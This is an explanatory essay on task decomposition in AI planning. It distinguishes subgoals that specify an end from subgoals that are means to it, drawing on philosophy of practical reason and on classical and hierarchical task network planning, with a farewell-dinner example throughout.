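# Task decomposition in AI planning: specifying a goal or finding means to it

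## What can breaking a goal into subgoals mean?

Task decomposition means replacing a goal or task with smaller ones that are easier to carry out. Planning programs, robot controllers and software assistants all do some version of it, as do software engineers, who break down what a customer wants until they reach requirements that someone can build. The smaller items are usually called subgoals or subtasks, and they can be of two rather different kinds. A subgoal may specify the goal more exactly, or it may be something to do beforehand to achieve the goal.

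Suppose a manager tells an assistant, human or software, to hold a farewell dinner for Ana on Friday. The assistant lists four things: a meal with Ana's six teammates, a speech, a restaurant booking and invitations. The meal and the speech together make up the dinner, so nothing further has to result from them for the dinner to take place. The booking and the invitations are means to it. The assistant could finish both on Tuesday, and the dinner might still never happen if the restaurant closed on Thursday. Most people would call all four items subgoals, and a diagram would probably connect each to "farewell dinner" with the same sort of line.

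### Ends, means and parts

An *end* is what an agent pursues at the point under discussion, whether or not it serves something further. The manager may want the dinner only because she hopes Ana will leave on good terms, but the dinner is the end for the assistant, who has only the instruction.

A *causal means* to an end is something distinct from the end that would help bring it about. Philosophers often use the word "means" more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several ways in which one thing can help bring about another. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on. Registering for a conference fulfils a precondition for attending it. Vaccination prevents a disease that might have stopped someone from completing the school year. Playing one measure of a sonata partly constitutes playing the sonata. The first three are distinct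 from what they help bring about, so they are causal means, and the assistant's list could include examples of each. Playing the measure is part of playing the sonata, so it is sometimes called a "constitutive means" instead. From here on, "means" refers only to causal means.

The measure is a *constituent* of the end, meaning a part of what achieving the end consists in. Ana's speech is a constituent of her dinner in the same way. But a farewell dinner doesn't have to include a speech, so somebody first has to decide that this one will.

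A *specification* of an end describes the same end more narrowly, so that whatever satisfies the narrower description also satisfies the wider one. For example, "a meal on Friday evening at which Ana eats with her six team-mates and one of them gives a speech" specifies "a farewell dinner for Ana on Friday". Any evening that fits the first description fits the second, but an evening without a speech could fit the second and not the first. A constituent of the end, such as the speech, usually doesn't satisfy the wider description on its own, since a speech in the office corridor is not a farewell dinner.

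In these terms, there are two kinds of step from a goal to a subgoal. In an *instrumental refinement*, the subgoal is a causal means to the goal, as when the assistant goes from "hold the dinner" to "book a table". In a *specificatory refinement*, the subgoal is either a more specific version of the goal or a constituent of it, as when the assistant goes from "hold the dinner" to "have a speech".

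These labels describe the step from a goal to a subgoal, so a subgoal by itself has neither. One branch of the assistant's list might run from the dinner to a booked table, then to a table for seven at half past seven, then to finding the restaurant's telephone number. The first step is instrumental. The second is specificatory, because a table for seven at half past seven is one way of having a booked table. The third is instrumental again. So it makes little sense to ask whether a whole tree of subgoals is instrumental or specificatory. We have to ask this of each *link*, meaning each connection that a formalism draws between a goal or task and one of its parts.

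Other cases in the dinner example are less obvious. Getting everyone round the same table could come before the shared meal or already be part of it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts and tests for such cases.

### How a planner works back from a goal

Classical planning, the oldest branch of automated planning, is a fairly clean example of instrumental refinement, and most of the other approaches borrow its vocabulary. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, explain the vocabulary with a person who wants to be outside the house with the keys. A *state* is a complete description of the situation in the model. Here it consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether the person is inside, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked, which makes eight possible states. An *action*, such as getting the keys or opening the door, turns one state into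 another. A *precondition* is a condition that must hold for the action to be possible, and an *effect* is something the action makes true or false. The goal is a set of conditions, and any state that meets all of them is a goal state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Here the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave.

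The notation most planners use descends from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute built in 1971 for a robot called Shakey. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set add(*a*) of conditions that it makes true and a set del(*a*) of conditions that it makes false. Doing *a* in state *s* gives the new state

(*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*),

which is the old state with the new facts put in and the outdated ones taken out.

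The house example shows all three relations. The goal is to be outside with the keys, and the door can be either locked or open, so two of the eight states are goal states. "Outside, with the keys, door locked" is one of these, so it specifies the goal. "Has the keys" holds in four states, including both goal states. It is a constituent of the goal because every way of achieving the goal includes it, but it isn't enough on its own. "Inside, with the keys, door open" is not a goal state, and is worth reaching only because the person can leave from there.

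How does a planner come up with that last subgoal? It could search forwards from the initial state, trying whatever is possible, but this wastes effort on actions that have nothing to do with the goal. The numbers grow quickly. In Aiello and Georgievski's freight example, 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations give 45 million versions of the single action of loading a container. The alternative is to start at the goal and search backwards. *Regression Planning*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, sets out the procedure. The planner picks an action that could come last. The action has to be useful, meaning that it achieves some part of the goal, and it has to be possible, meaning that the whole goal can be true immediately afterwards. The planner then works out what must hold just before that action. If the goal is *g*, the new subgoal is

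pre(*a*) ∪ (*g* \ effects(*a*)),

that is, the preconditions of the action together with whatever parts of the goal the action doesn't achieve. The planner repeats this until it reaches a subgoal that is already true in the initial state.

In the textbook's example, a robot must be holding coffee in the office. The last action has to be a move into the office from a neighbouring location. It can't be picking up coffee, because the robot can only do that in the coffee shop and would still be there afterwards. The new subgoal is to be in the neighbouring location holding coffee.

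Ana's dinner works the same way once someone writes its goal as two conditions, "meal shared" and "speech given". The table shows one branch of the search, in which the speech comes after the meal.

| Action, working backwards | Its preconditions | What it achieves | What must hold before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the speech | Speech written; team at the restaurant | Speech given | Meal shared; speech written; team at the restaurant |
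| Eat together | Table booked; team at the restaurant | Meal shared | Speech written; team at the restaurant; table booked |
| Travel to the restaurant | Invitations sent | Team at the restaurant | Speech written; table booked; invitations sent |

If the assistant can write a speech, book a table and send invitations without further preparation, the search is nearly over. The plan is to do those three jobs first, then work through the rows of the table from the bottom up.

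The planner added the condition "table booked" to its search because eating together requires a table, and it considered eating together because that action results in a shared meal. This is a very clear example of instrumental refinement, since each new condition comes from an action, and the model contains the causal links that justify adding it.

Even so, the last column lists more than means. In the first row, "meal shared" is a constituent of the dinner, which the planner carried over from the original goal because the speech did nothing to achieve it. It appears in the same list as "speech written". This does no harm when finding a plan, since both conditions have to hold at that point whatever the reason.

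The example of the person leaving the house shows how the reason for a subgoal can be lost. Having the keys is both part of the goal and a precondition of opening the door. When the planner works back through that action, "has the keys" enters the union as a precondition and as a leftover part of the goal, but the resulting set contains it only once. The set alone doesn't show that the keys are wanted for two reasons. The difference matters because a person who needed the keys only to open the door could leave them in the hall on the way out, but this person's goal is to be outside with the keys.

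The example also depends on the modeller having written the actions sensibly. STRIPS allows any condition in the model to be a precondition. A modeller could add a bookkeeping action, "hold the farewell dinner", with "meal shared" and "speech given" as its preconditions and "dinner held" as its effect. The search would run as before, but the meal and the speech would now look like things to do before the dinner, even though they are parts of it. Backward search finds causal means when the actions describe causes, but the notation can't guarantee that they do.

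This kind of search also never specifies an end. A classical goal must consist of conditions that the model already contains, so someone must turn "farewell dinner" into "meal shared" and "speech given" before the planner starts. That can be a large part of the work. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) gives the example of Aramis, an automated transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. Aramis was supposed to give each passenger a seat that would carry them from point to point without stops or changes. Millgram observes that this was not yet definite enough for anyone to ask a supplier to bid on a part.

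### Four other formalisms

Classical planning leaves most specification to the person who writes the problem. Other formalisms let users specify a breakdown of the goal or task, and four families of them are used widely enough to examine here.

*Hierarchical task networks* are for planning problems in which people already know the usual ways of doing a job. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes how the planner starts from high-level tasks and uses rules called *methods* to replace each *compound task* with subtasks, until only executable actions remain. A compound task is one that cannot be executed directly.

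*Belief-desire-intention agents* are programs that have to keep acting while their surroundings change. They commit to a course of action so that they don't have to reconsider everything at each moment. The idea owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* summarises his view that people treat their earlier intentions and plans as fixed, though open to revision, when deciding what to do next.

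*Options* come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to behave. An option is an action that extends over time, with its own policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each state) and its own rule for when to stop. With options, a robot can learn or plan using "go to the door" as a single unit instead of a long series of motor commands.

*KAOS* is a method from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering for deciding what a system should do. Its goal models connect a project's broad aims to requirements that are each precise enough to assign to one component or person.

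All four formalisms draw links from something larger to something smaller, and a user could enter Ana's dinner into any of them. The first thing to find out about each is whether it distinguishes the two relations, so that the link to "speech" would differ in some way from the link to "table booked".

The other question is whether confusing the two kinds of subgoal matters. It may not matter much while everything goes to plan, because the assistant has to see to the speech and the table either way. But if the restaurant cancels on Friday morning, an assistant that treats the table as part of the goal, rather than a means to it, could report that the dinner is off, when the team would have been happy to eat in Ana's garden. The distinction may also affect a well-known prediction about advanced AI, that systems with very different ends will tend towards some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring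 resources. That prediction is about means, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to subgoals that specify the end.

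## How can one tell a specification of an end from a means to it?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about the things "towards" their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. He takes healing as given and works back from it until he reaches something he can do straight away, much as a regression planner works back from its goal. English translators have often put "means" for "the things towards the ends". If that translation is right, Aristotle's account doesn't allow for deliberation about what an end consists of.

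Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle's phrase covers two relations. The first is between a means and a settled end, as when someone who is cold puts on a cloak. The second holds when a thing's existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". Wiggins calls such a thing a constituent and cites passages where Aristotle seems to have constituents in mind. In one, from the *Metaphysics*, a doctor warms a patient's body by rubbing it, and Aristotle describes the warmth as either a part of health or something that leads to a part of health.

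Wiggins uses "constituent" for both kinds of specificatory refinement. An evening at which Ana eats with her six team-mates and hears a speech would be a total realization of "a farewell dinner for Ana", which this report calls a specification. The speech would be a partial realization, or a constituent in the narrower sense.

Most commentators now agree that Aristotle allowed for deliberation about how to specify an end. Others take literally his claim that we do not deliberate about ends. They point out that he used "deliberation" only for matters within our power, which he thought our ends are not, and that people can still reflect on their ends in other ways. On either reading, working out what health is differs from working out how to restore it.

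### Parts of an action

J. L. Ackrill explained the part-whole relation with golf in his lecture *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974). A golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, and putting is part of playing golf, whereas buying clubs might help bring the game about. Someone may likewise play golf for the sake of a good holiday, because the golf is part of what makes the holiday good. Ackrill wanted to explain how Aristotle could think that people pursue certain activities both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness (*eudaimonia*). His answer was that the activities are ingredients of happiness. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of a book by the philosopher Henry Richardson, reads Aristotle similarly and adds that good activities don't owe their goodness to what they contribute to happiness.

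Candace Vogler counts both means to an end and parts of it as "calculative" reasons, because each is a step towards the point at which the action is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* gives the example of making a persimmon and hazelnut salad, where buying the watercress is a means to making the salad and chopping the nuts is part of making it. Following the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, Vogler finds the steps by asking "Why?". The answers don't show which steps are means and which are parts, since "I'm making a salad" explains both buying the cress and chopping the nuts. Ana's dinner would likewise explain both the speech and the booking.

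Ackrill's two golf examples also differ from each other. The rules of golf make putting part of the game, whereas a holiday needn't include golf. Golf becomes a constituent of this holiday once the holidaymaker decides that a good holiday, this time, includes golf. Similarly, when the assistant goes from "farewell dinner" to "speech" in planning Ana's dinner, it combines two steps, narrowing the end to a dinner with a speech and then picking out the speech as part of that narrower end. The meal needs no such decision, because an evening without a meal wouldn't be a dinner. Whether something is a constituent of an end therefore depends on how the end is described, and often somebody has had to choose the description.

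### Making an end definite enough to act on

Many ends start out too vague to plan for, so somebody has to choose how to specify them. The French transport project Aramis was one example. Millgram imagines a commuter stuck in traffic who hears about it and wants someone to build it, and Millgram's answer is "build what?". There was little point in asking how to bring Aramis about until its designers had finished deciding what it would be. On a smaller scale, the assistant can't book a table until it knows how many people are coming. Richardson had already argued in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that it often helps to specify an end more concretely before trying to act on it.

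Aurel Kolnai went further in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), whose title contradicts Aristotle's remark. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* summarises Kolnai's view as the claim that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends, and that reasoning about means is really theoretical. In the dinner example, a stranger with no interest in Ana could find out whether the restaurant takes bookings for seven, because that is a question of fact, but deciding what sort of evening to hold is not just a question of fact. Kolnai's conclusion may be too strong, since the assistant still has to act on what it learns about restaurants, but he is right that the two tasks need different inputs.

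The most exact account of specification is Richardson's. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats it as a relation between two ends or two norms, and as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three conditions that Richardson places on it. One norm specifies another if:

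1. whatever satisfies the absolute counterpart of the narrower norm also satisfies the absolute counterpart of the wider one;
2. the narrower norm adds substantive clauses to the wider one, and doesn't merely rearrange its logical form or create an exception;
3. those clauses are relevant to the wider norm.

The *absolute counterpart* of a norm is the same norm read as having no exceptions. Richardson needs this concept because he thinks the norms and ends people start from needn't hold in every possible case.

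"A meal on Friday at which Ana eats with her six team-mates and one of them gives a speech" meets all three conditions as a specification of the farewell dinner. A booked table and the speech both fail the first condition, because neither is a dinner. So on Richardson's definition, a constituent such as the speech is not itself a specification, although a specification can mention it.

Furlan doubts that specification can do everything Richardson wants from it, because the narrower norm has to stay true to the wider one and yet change its content so that norms which used to conflict no longer do. His worry looks justified in a case from *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation*. In it, van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018) ask whether trials of new anticoagulant drugs should have included premenopausal women, who may have a higher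 risk of bleeding. One relevant norm is that the benefit of joining a trial should generally outweigh the harm to the participant. They suggest that people might respecify this norm so that it covers only participants who are not altruistically motivated. But this change loosens the norm, because a trial that exposed altruistic volunteers to more harm than benefit would satisfy the new version and breach the old one.

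This problem seldom arises for an end like the dinner, because adding "with a speech" only makes the end harder to achieve. It can arise for instructions about the dinner. If the manager says to invite everyone on the team, and the assistant narrows this to team members who work in the office, the new instruction is more detailed but can be met by inviting fewer people.

### Specifications that mention means

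The clauses that Richardson allows can state what is to happen, where, when, why and by whom, and also "by what means". Furlan includes that phrase when he reports the definition, and van der Wilt and colleagues quote it from Richardson's 1990 article on specifying norms.

"Hold a farewell dinner for Ana on Friday by booking a table at the restaurant" specifies "hold a farewell dinner for Ana on Friday", because any evening that satisfies the longer description satisfies the shorter one, and the added clause is substantive and relevant. The booking itself is still a means, since it helps to cause the dinner that the longer description specifies. But anyone could disguise an instrumental refinement by rewriting the subgoal to repeat the whole goal and then add the means, so a tree in which every subgoal entails the goal above it could still be full of means.

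The word "by" can introduce either a means to an end or a specification of it. Furlan's example is a norm to respect patients' autonomy by doing what their advance directives ask once they can no longer decide for themselves. Following the directive is what respecting the patient's autonomy consists in at that stage. It doesn't cause that respect in the way that a booking helps to cause a dinner.

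People also sometimes care how an end comes about. Ana's team might want to cook for her as a present, in which case even good catered food wouldn't do. Cooking would then be a means to having food on the table and also part of what the team wants, which is a dinner they have cooked. Whether to classify the cooking as a means or a part therefore depends on which end is in question.

### Four tests

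The four tests below turn these distinctions into questions one can ask about any link. The meaning test adapts Wiggins's distinction, and the distinctness test relies on a principle of David Hume's. The bypass and breakdown tests are original to this reference.

One test is whether the link to the end holds by meaning alone, as it does for a specification, or only given causal laws, as it does for a means. An evening with a meal, Ana's team-mates and a speech is a farewell dinner because of what "farewell dinner" means. A booked table helps to bring a dinner about only because restaurants keep tables for people who book them, and invitations help only if people read them and turn up. "Meaning" has to include local custom here. In an example of Sylvan's, someone knocks before entering your room because knocking is what respecting your privacy consists of on this occasion. Knocking might not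 be enough in another household, but that would be because the custom was different, not because the causal laws were.

The bypass test is to check whether the subgoal would still matter if the end came about another way. Suppose one of the team offers her garden for the dinner. The assistant no longer needs the table, and if everyone has already heard about the plan, it can skip the invitations too. It can't skip the speech, because the end is a dinner with a speech. The test covers only whether the subgoal still matters for this end. The manager might want to keep the booking because she likes the restaurant, but that would be a separate reason.

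*Is the subgoal a distinct event from the end?* Hume held that a cause and its effect are distinct, so if two descriptions pick out one event, neither can describe a means to the other. The booking on Tuesday is a distinct event from the dinner on Friday. The speech happens within the dinner. The evening with a meal and a speech is the dinner itself, more fully described. (Alvin Goldman, who individuated acts very finely, would count two acts here, though he wouldn't say that one caused the other.) Sylvan would also divide the distinct events into means and preconditions. On this view, going to the park puts someone in a position to fly a kite but isn't a means of flying it. In the sense used here, going to the park is a means, because it is distinct from flying the kite and helps it to happen.

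Another test is whether the agent would revise the plan or the end if the subgoal became impossible. Michael Bratman asks a similar question about when an agent should reconsider its plans. If the restaurant closes, the assistant looks for another place and the end stays the same. If nobody is willing to give a speech, the assistant has to ask the manager about the end itself, namely whether a dinner without a speech would do. Revising an end is different from failing to achieve it. If every restaurant and kitchen in town were closed on Friday, there would be no dinner, but the manager would still have wanted the same one.

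The table gives the results assuming the manager has approved the fuller description of the evening, so it is now the assistant's end. The invitations have the same result as the booked table.

| Test | Evening with the whole team and a speech | Speech | Booked table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Holds by meaning | Holds by meaning | Needs causal laws |
| Bypass | Still matters | Still matters | No longer matters |
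| Distinctness | Same event as the dinner | Part of the dinner | Separate, earlier event |
| Breakdown | Manager reconsiders the end | Manager reconsiders the end | Assistant changes the plan |

Without that assumption, some of the results change. If the manager never mentioned a speech, and the assistant added one only to have something definite to arrange, the assistant could drop the speech as readily as it would change restaurants. The bypass and breakdown tests would then group the speech with the booked table. The meaning and distinctness tests would give the same answers as before, because a speech at a dinner is part of that dinner whoever thought of it. These two tests concern how the subgoal relates to the end, while the bypass and breakdown tests are better for finding out which end the agent has.

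### Is specifying just another way of finding means?

Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. An instrumentalist might say that specifying an end is only means-end reasoning under another description. On this view, the assistant wants a farewell dinner for Ana to take place, and an evening with a speech and an evening with a slideshow are two ways to bring that about. Philosophers may call these evenings "constitutive means", but the assistant chooses between them as it would choose between two restaurants.

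Sylvan replies that this misdescribes how people reason. Someone who knocks on your door does bring about a state in which your privacy is respected, and an observer could model the knock as a means to that state. But the person knocking needn't be trying to bring anything about. She intends to respect your privacy, and knocking is how one does that here. Sylvan adds an example from Richardson, in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that only one salad on the menu fits, and thinks it would be very nice. The diner now wants the salad for its own sake, and so has reasoned from a general intention to a specific one without identifying a means.

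Sylvan then concedes that a diner who found the salad merely tolerable might order it as a means to eating something vegetarian. This seems to concede too much, because eating the salad is eating something vegetarian, not a cause of it, however little the diner looks forward to the salad. Sylvan reaches a different answer by treating the reasoner's attitude as decisive, whereas the meaning and distinctness tests depend only on how the two things are related.

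Not much depends on whether we call the speech a "means", since it is part of the dinner either way, unlike the booking. Sylvan agrees with the philosopher Robert Audi that the term "constitutive means" obscures a real difference. Vogler puts both relations under one heading but keeps them apart as subclasses.

A more serious objection is that deliberation that changes an end can't be rational. Richardson imagines an opponent who argues this and calls his conclusion that we can deliberate about ends a "purely verbal victory". In one of Garver's examples, someone sets out to become a doctor, learns more about what becoming and being a doctor involve, and finds law school more and more appealing. Richardson would say that this person has reasoned about ends. An instrumentalist could answer that the person's ends have changed, or that the person always wanted something else, such as interesting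 work, and has found a better route to it. The disagreement is partly narrower than it looks, because Fehige's definition makes an exception for cases that affect how far we attain our ends. An instrumentalist can therefore agree that it would be irrational to specify Ana's dinner in a way that ruined the rest of the manager's week.

One can tell a specification from a means without settling the dispute over whether one specification can be more rational than another. An instrumentalist who denies this can still accept that the speech is part of the dinner and the booking isn't. Kolnai, at the other extreme, regards only reasoning about ends as practical, and he too needs to distinguish ends from means.

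### Where the tests disagree

One hard case is the dinner that the team wants to cook. By the meaning test, cooking is a means to the meal, because it produces the meal by cutting and heating food. By the bypass test, cooking still matters even if a caterer brings food. The two answers conflict only because they concern different ends. Cooking is a means to "food on the table" and part of the specification of "a dinner that we have cooked", just as the keys in the planning example were wanted for two reasons.

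Getting everyone round the same table for a team meal includes both a means and part of the end. Arriving and sitting down are means, because they happen before the meal and make it possible. Being at the table together lasts throughout the meal and is part of eating together. A planner that has only the condition "team at the restaurant" treats both as preconditions.

The case is harder if the manager wants the dinner to be a surprise, because Ana must then not know about it beforehand. Her not knowing comes before the dinner, so it looks like a means by the distinctness test, but not by the meaning test, because a dinner she already knows about isn't a surprise, whatever the causal laws are. The breakdown test agrees with the meaning test, since if she finds out on Thursday, the team can still hold a dinner, but not the one the manager wanted. The meaning test should probably take precedence,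 because the end includes a condition on what happens before the dinner, so something earlier can be part of achieving it. The team's silence during the week is still a means, as it only helps to keep Ana from knowing.

In Vogler's salad example, whether chopping the nuts is a part of the end or a means to it depends on how the end is described. Chopping is part of *making* a salad but a cause of *having* one, and both descriptions fit what the cook is doing. A classical planner's goals are conditions, such as "salad ready", so it will treat chopping as a means. A planner that starts from the task of making a salad could treat the same chopping as a part.

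## What does a hierarchical task network say about the task it splits?

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts from something to do, such as holding a dinner, rather than from conditions to make true, as a classical planner does. HTN planners date from the mid-1970s, but for about twenty years nobody clearly defined what their tasks meant or what counted as a solution. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined both, and much of the later theoretical work uses these definitions or a simplified version of them.

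### Tasks, methods and solutions

The formalism has three kinds of task. A *primitive task* is an action the agent can carry out directly. A *goal task* is a condition to make true, such as having a house. A *compound task* is an activity that involves several other tasks, such as building a house. Erol, Hendler and Nau point out in *UMCP*, a conference paper that presents their planner, that buying a house would achieve the goal of having one but isn't a way of building one. A round trip to New York is easier to express as a compound task than as a goal, because the traveller ends up where they started.

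A *task network* is a list of tasks together with constraints on them:

[(*n*₁ : *α*₁) … (*n*ₘ : *α*ₘ), *φ*]

Each *α* is a task, each *n* is its label, and *φ* is a formula that states the constraints. The formula can order tasks, with *n*₁ ≺ *n*₂ meaning that *n*₁ comes first. It can also require a condition *l* to hold just before a task, written (*l*, *n*), just after it, (*n*, *l*), or all the way from one task to another, (*n*, *l*, *n*′). A method is a pair (*α*, *d*), where *α* is a compound task or a goal task and *d* is a network that may replace it.

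A plan is a sequence of primitive tasks. It solves a network of primitive tasks if it consists of exactly those tasks, in an order that satisfies *φ*, and each action is possible in the state where it is carried out. It solves a network that contains non-primitive tasks if it solves at least one of the networks that result from applying a method. So a sequence of actions that no series of methods could produce is not a solution, even if it leads to the same final state as a solution.

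### Planning the dinner

Suppose the assistant has a compound task, "hold a farewell dinner for Ana", and two methods for it.

| Method | Subtasks | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Send invitations; write a speech; book a table; travel to the restaurant; eat together; give the speech | The restaurant has a free table just before the booking; the table stays booked until the meal; the speech follows the meal |
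| Garden | Send invitations; write a speech; cook; travel to the garden; eat together; give the speech | The garden's owner has agreed; the food stays ready until the meal; the speech follows the meal |

In the notation above, the central part of the restaurant method is

The task network [(*n*₁ : book a table) (*n*₂ : eat together) (*n*₃ : give the speech), (table free, *n*₁) ∧ (*n*₁ ≺ *n*₂) ∧ (*n*₁, table booked, *n*₂) ∧ (*n*₂ ≺ *n*₃)] lists three tasks and the constraints on them. The table must be free immediately before it is booked, and it must stay booked until the meal. The booking comes before the meal, and the meal comes before the speech.

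The planner, UMCP, then works as follows:

1. It starts with a network that contains only "hold a farewell dinner for Ana". This is a compound task, so the planner chooses a method for it, say the restaurant.
2. It replaces the task with the six subtasks and adds their constraints. If the original network required the dinner to finish before some other task, the last of the new subtasks must now come before that task.
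3. Procedures called *critics* look for conflicts, such as another task that would cancel the booking before the meal, and add constraints to prevent them.
4. Only primitive tasks remain, so the planner looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints. If the restaurant has a free table, it finds one and returns the six actions.
5. If the restaurant is full, no order works, because none of the subtasks can free a table. The planner goes back and tries the garden.

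Erol and colleagues proved that any plan UMCP returns is a solution, and that if UMCP fails, no solution exists. Both results are relative to the methods it is given.

The free table is a *filter condition*, which the planner checks but doesn't try to bring about. Conditions it should bring about go into the network as goal tasks. Both kinds exist because users may not want every obstacle removed. In an example from Erol and colleagues, one way of getting to New York is to drive, which requires a driving licence. An agent without a licence could learn to drive and get one, but a user who finds this unacceptable can make the licence a filter condition.

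The speech and the booking appear in the same list of subtasks, and nothing in their links to the dinner shows that the speech is part of it and the booking is a means to it. The network contains some causal information, but only about how subtasks relate to each other. The constraint that the table stay booked until the meal suggests that the booking is for the meal, and no similar constraint connects the speech to anything later. This is only a hint, since the modeller could use the same kind of constraint to keep the decorations up until the speech just because the team likes them.

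### Methods as grammar rules

Erol and colleagues used a proof based on formal grammars to answer researchers who had dismissed compound tasks as just a way to speed up a search that a classical planner could do anyway. A grammar builds sentences from rules, such as one that lets a sentence consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Methods build plans in the same way, with compound tasks in place of phrases and primitive tasks in place of words. The rule *X* → *Y Z* becomes a method that replaces task *X* with *Y* followed by *Z*.

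Suppose Ana's team wants some number of toasts, followed by the same number of replies. A compound task called "toasting" needs only two methods to produce this. One replaces "toasting" with a toast and then a reply, and the other replaces it with a toast, more "toasting", and then a reply. Applying the longer method twice and then the shorter one gives three toasts followed by three replies. The numbers match however often the planner repeats the longer method.

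No classical planning problem with the same actions has exactly these plans as its solutions. It would have to count the toasts, but a model with *k* facts has only 2^*k* states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. The solutions to a classical problem always form a *regular* set, the kind that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Task networks can produce any *context-free* set, a larger class that includes the set of toast plans. They can also reproduce any classical problem, using methods that replace a goal with an arbitrary action followed by the same goal, so they are strictly more expressive.

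The proof shows that removing methods can change which plans count as solutions, so methods do more than speed up the search. But it doesn't show that subtasks are parts of the end. A rule can list a means, such as "book a table", alongside "eat together", just as a grammar rule can list a noun phrase alongside a verb phrase.

### Definition or advice?

One can read a method either as a definition of what counts as performing the task or as advice on how to achieve an unstated effect.

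The definitional reading is close to what Erol and colleagues intended. They write that tasks are "ends by themselves", and in their formalism only primitive tasks change the state of the world. Bercher, Höller and colleagues, in *More than a Name?*, describe the compound tasks of the standard formalism as "just names". Renaming "hold a farewell dinner for Ana" to "task 17" would not change the plans the planner returns, because its only information about the task is the pair of methods.

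The semantics partly supports this reading. A method (*α*, *d*) is correct only if every plan for *d* is also a plan for *α*. This closely resembles Richardson's first condition on specification, that whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the wider one. So the restaurant network as a whole specifies the task, and each subtask is part of the specified activity. The method by itself establishes only that this is *one* way to perform the task. The definition of a solution excludes other ways, because it requires a plan to follow from the methods.

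On this reading, booking a table is part of the task, which could be the whole activity of organising and holding a dinner. Booking is part of that activity much as chopping nuts is part of making a salad, but it is still a means to the dinner itself. A modeller can make any means part of some activity by defining the activity broadly enough, so we can't tell from the method how the booking relates to what the manager wanted.

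On the advisory reading, the unwritten effect might be "meal shared and speech given", and the methods are two good ways to achieve it. Erol and colleagues discuss a version of this view that drops compound tasks and treats the methods for goal tasks as heuristics. They call it coherent but too restrictive. The view suits goal tasks best, because they state the condition to achieve and need no action if it already holds. With a compound task, someone has to guess the intended effect.

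Whether the methods define the task or are only advice on performing it makes a difference only when none of them works. Suppose the restaurant is full, the garden is unavailable, and a team-mate suggests a takeaway in the park followed by the speech. This is an acceptable way of performing the task, which the modeller didn't think of, if the methods are advice, but not if they define the task.

### What the modeller had in mind

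Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava (1998), in *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains*, describe a similar case in which a traveller in Phoenix wants to be in San Francisco. Their model has methods for going by bus and by train, both of which include buying a ticket. Hitch-hiking or riding the bus without a ticket would also get the traveller there, but no method produces either plan. They treat methods as the user's prescriptions about what makes a good plan, so a planner that never finds these two plans hasn't failed.

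What a hierarchical task network shows about a task depends on whether its methods allow every plan the user would accept. Kambhampati and colleagues call this *schema completeness*, and distinguish it from *planner completeness*, which means the planner can find every plan the methods allow. An algorithm can guarantee planner completeness, but only people who know the domain can check schema completeness. The researchers found surprisingly little acknowledgement in the literature that this check was needed.

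The ticket is hard to fit into either reading. It isn't part of being in San Francisco, and it isn't strictly needed to get there, since a bus can carry a passenger who hasn't paid. The user presumably wants to get there without cheating the bus company, and paying is part of that narrower end. So a method's list of means can include a specification of the end that appears nowhere else in the model.

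Hitch-hiking raises a different problem, because the user may have excluded it or just forgotten it. To deal with this, Kambhampati and colleagues add a label, *hierarchicalized(c)*, which means that every desirable plan for achieving condition *c* goes through one of the compound actions provided for it. If "in San Francisco" has the label, the planner doesn't consider hitch-hiking. Otherwise it may, though the paper recommends trying the compound actions first. The label comes close to marking whether the methods determine which plans are acceptable or are only advice. But it applies to all the ways of achieving a condition, so it can't mark the ticket and the bus ride differently.

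### Letting the planner add actions

Another response to incomplete methods is *task insertion*. Geier and Bercher, in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, define two kinds of solution. An ordinary solution comes from the initial task by decomposition alone. In a *hybrid* solution, the planner can also add any primitive tasks and further ordering constraints, but it can't remove anything that the methods put in.

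Suppose the modeller leaves the booking out of the restaurant method, but the action "eat together" has "table booked" as a precondition. Decomposition alone then produces a plan that nobody can carry out, whereas a planner with task insertion can add the booking. Now suppose the modeller includes the booking but forgets the speech. No other action requires a speech, so the plan works without one and the planner need not add it. Task insertion can supply a missing means, but it makes up for a missing part of the task only if another action requires that part.

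This suggests that a sensible method lists what the task consists in and lets the planner find the means. In *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, Alford, Bercher and Aha count it as a practical benefit that modellers can leave the hierarchy incomplete. ChatHTN, a planner by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), also draws on a language model's approximate plans. But a modeller can list means too. If the restaurant method includes a booking, the planner has to keep it even at a restaurant that would have seated the team without one.

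Task insertion also undermines methods that modellers intended as definitions, because a method then specifies the minimum set of tasks instead of the exact set. The planner could add a fourth reply after three toasts and three replies, or add driving lessons for the agent who has no licence.

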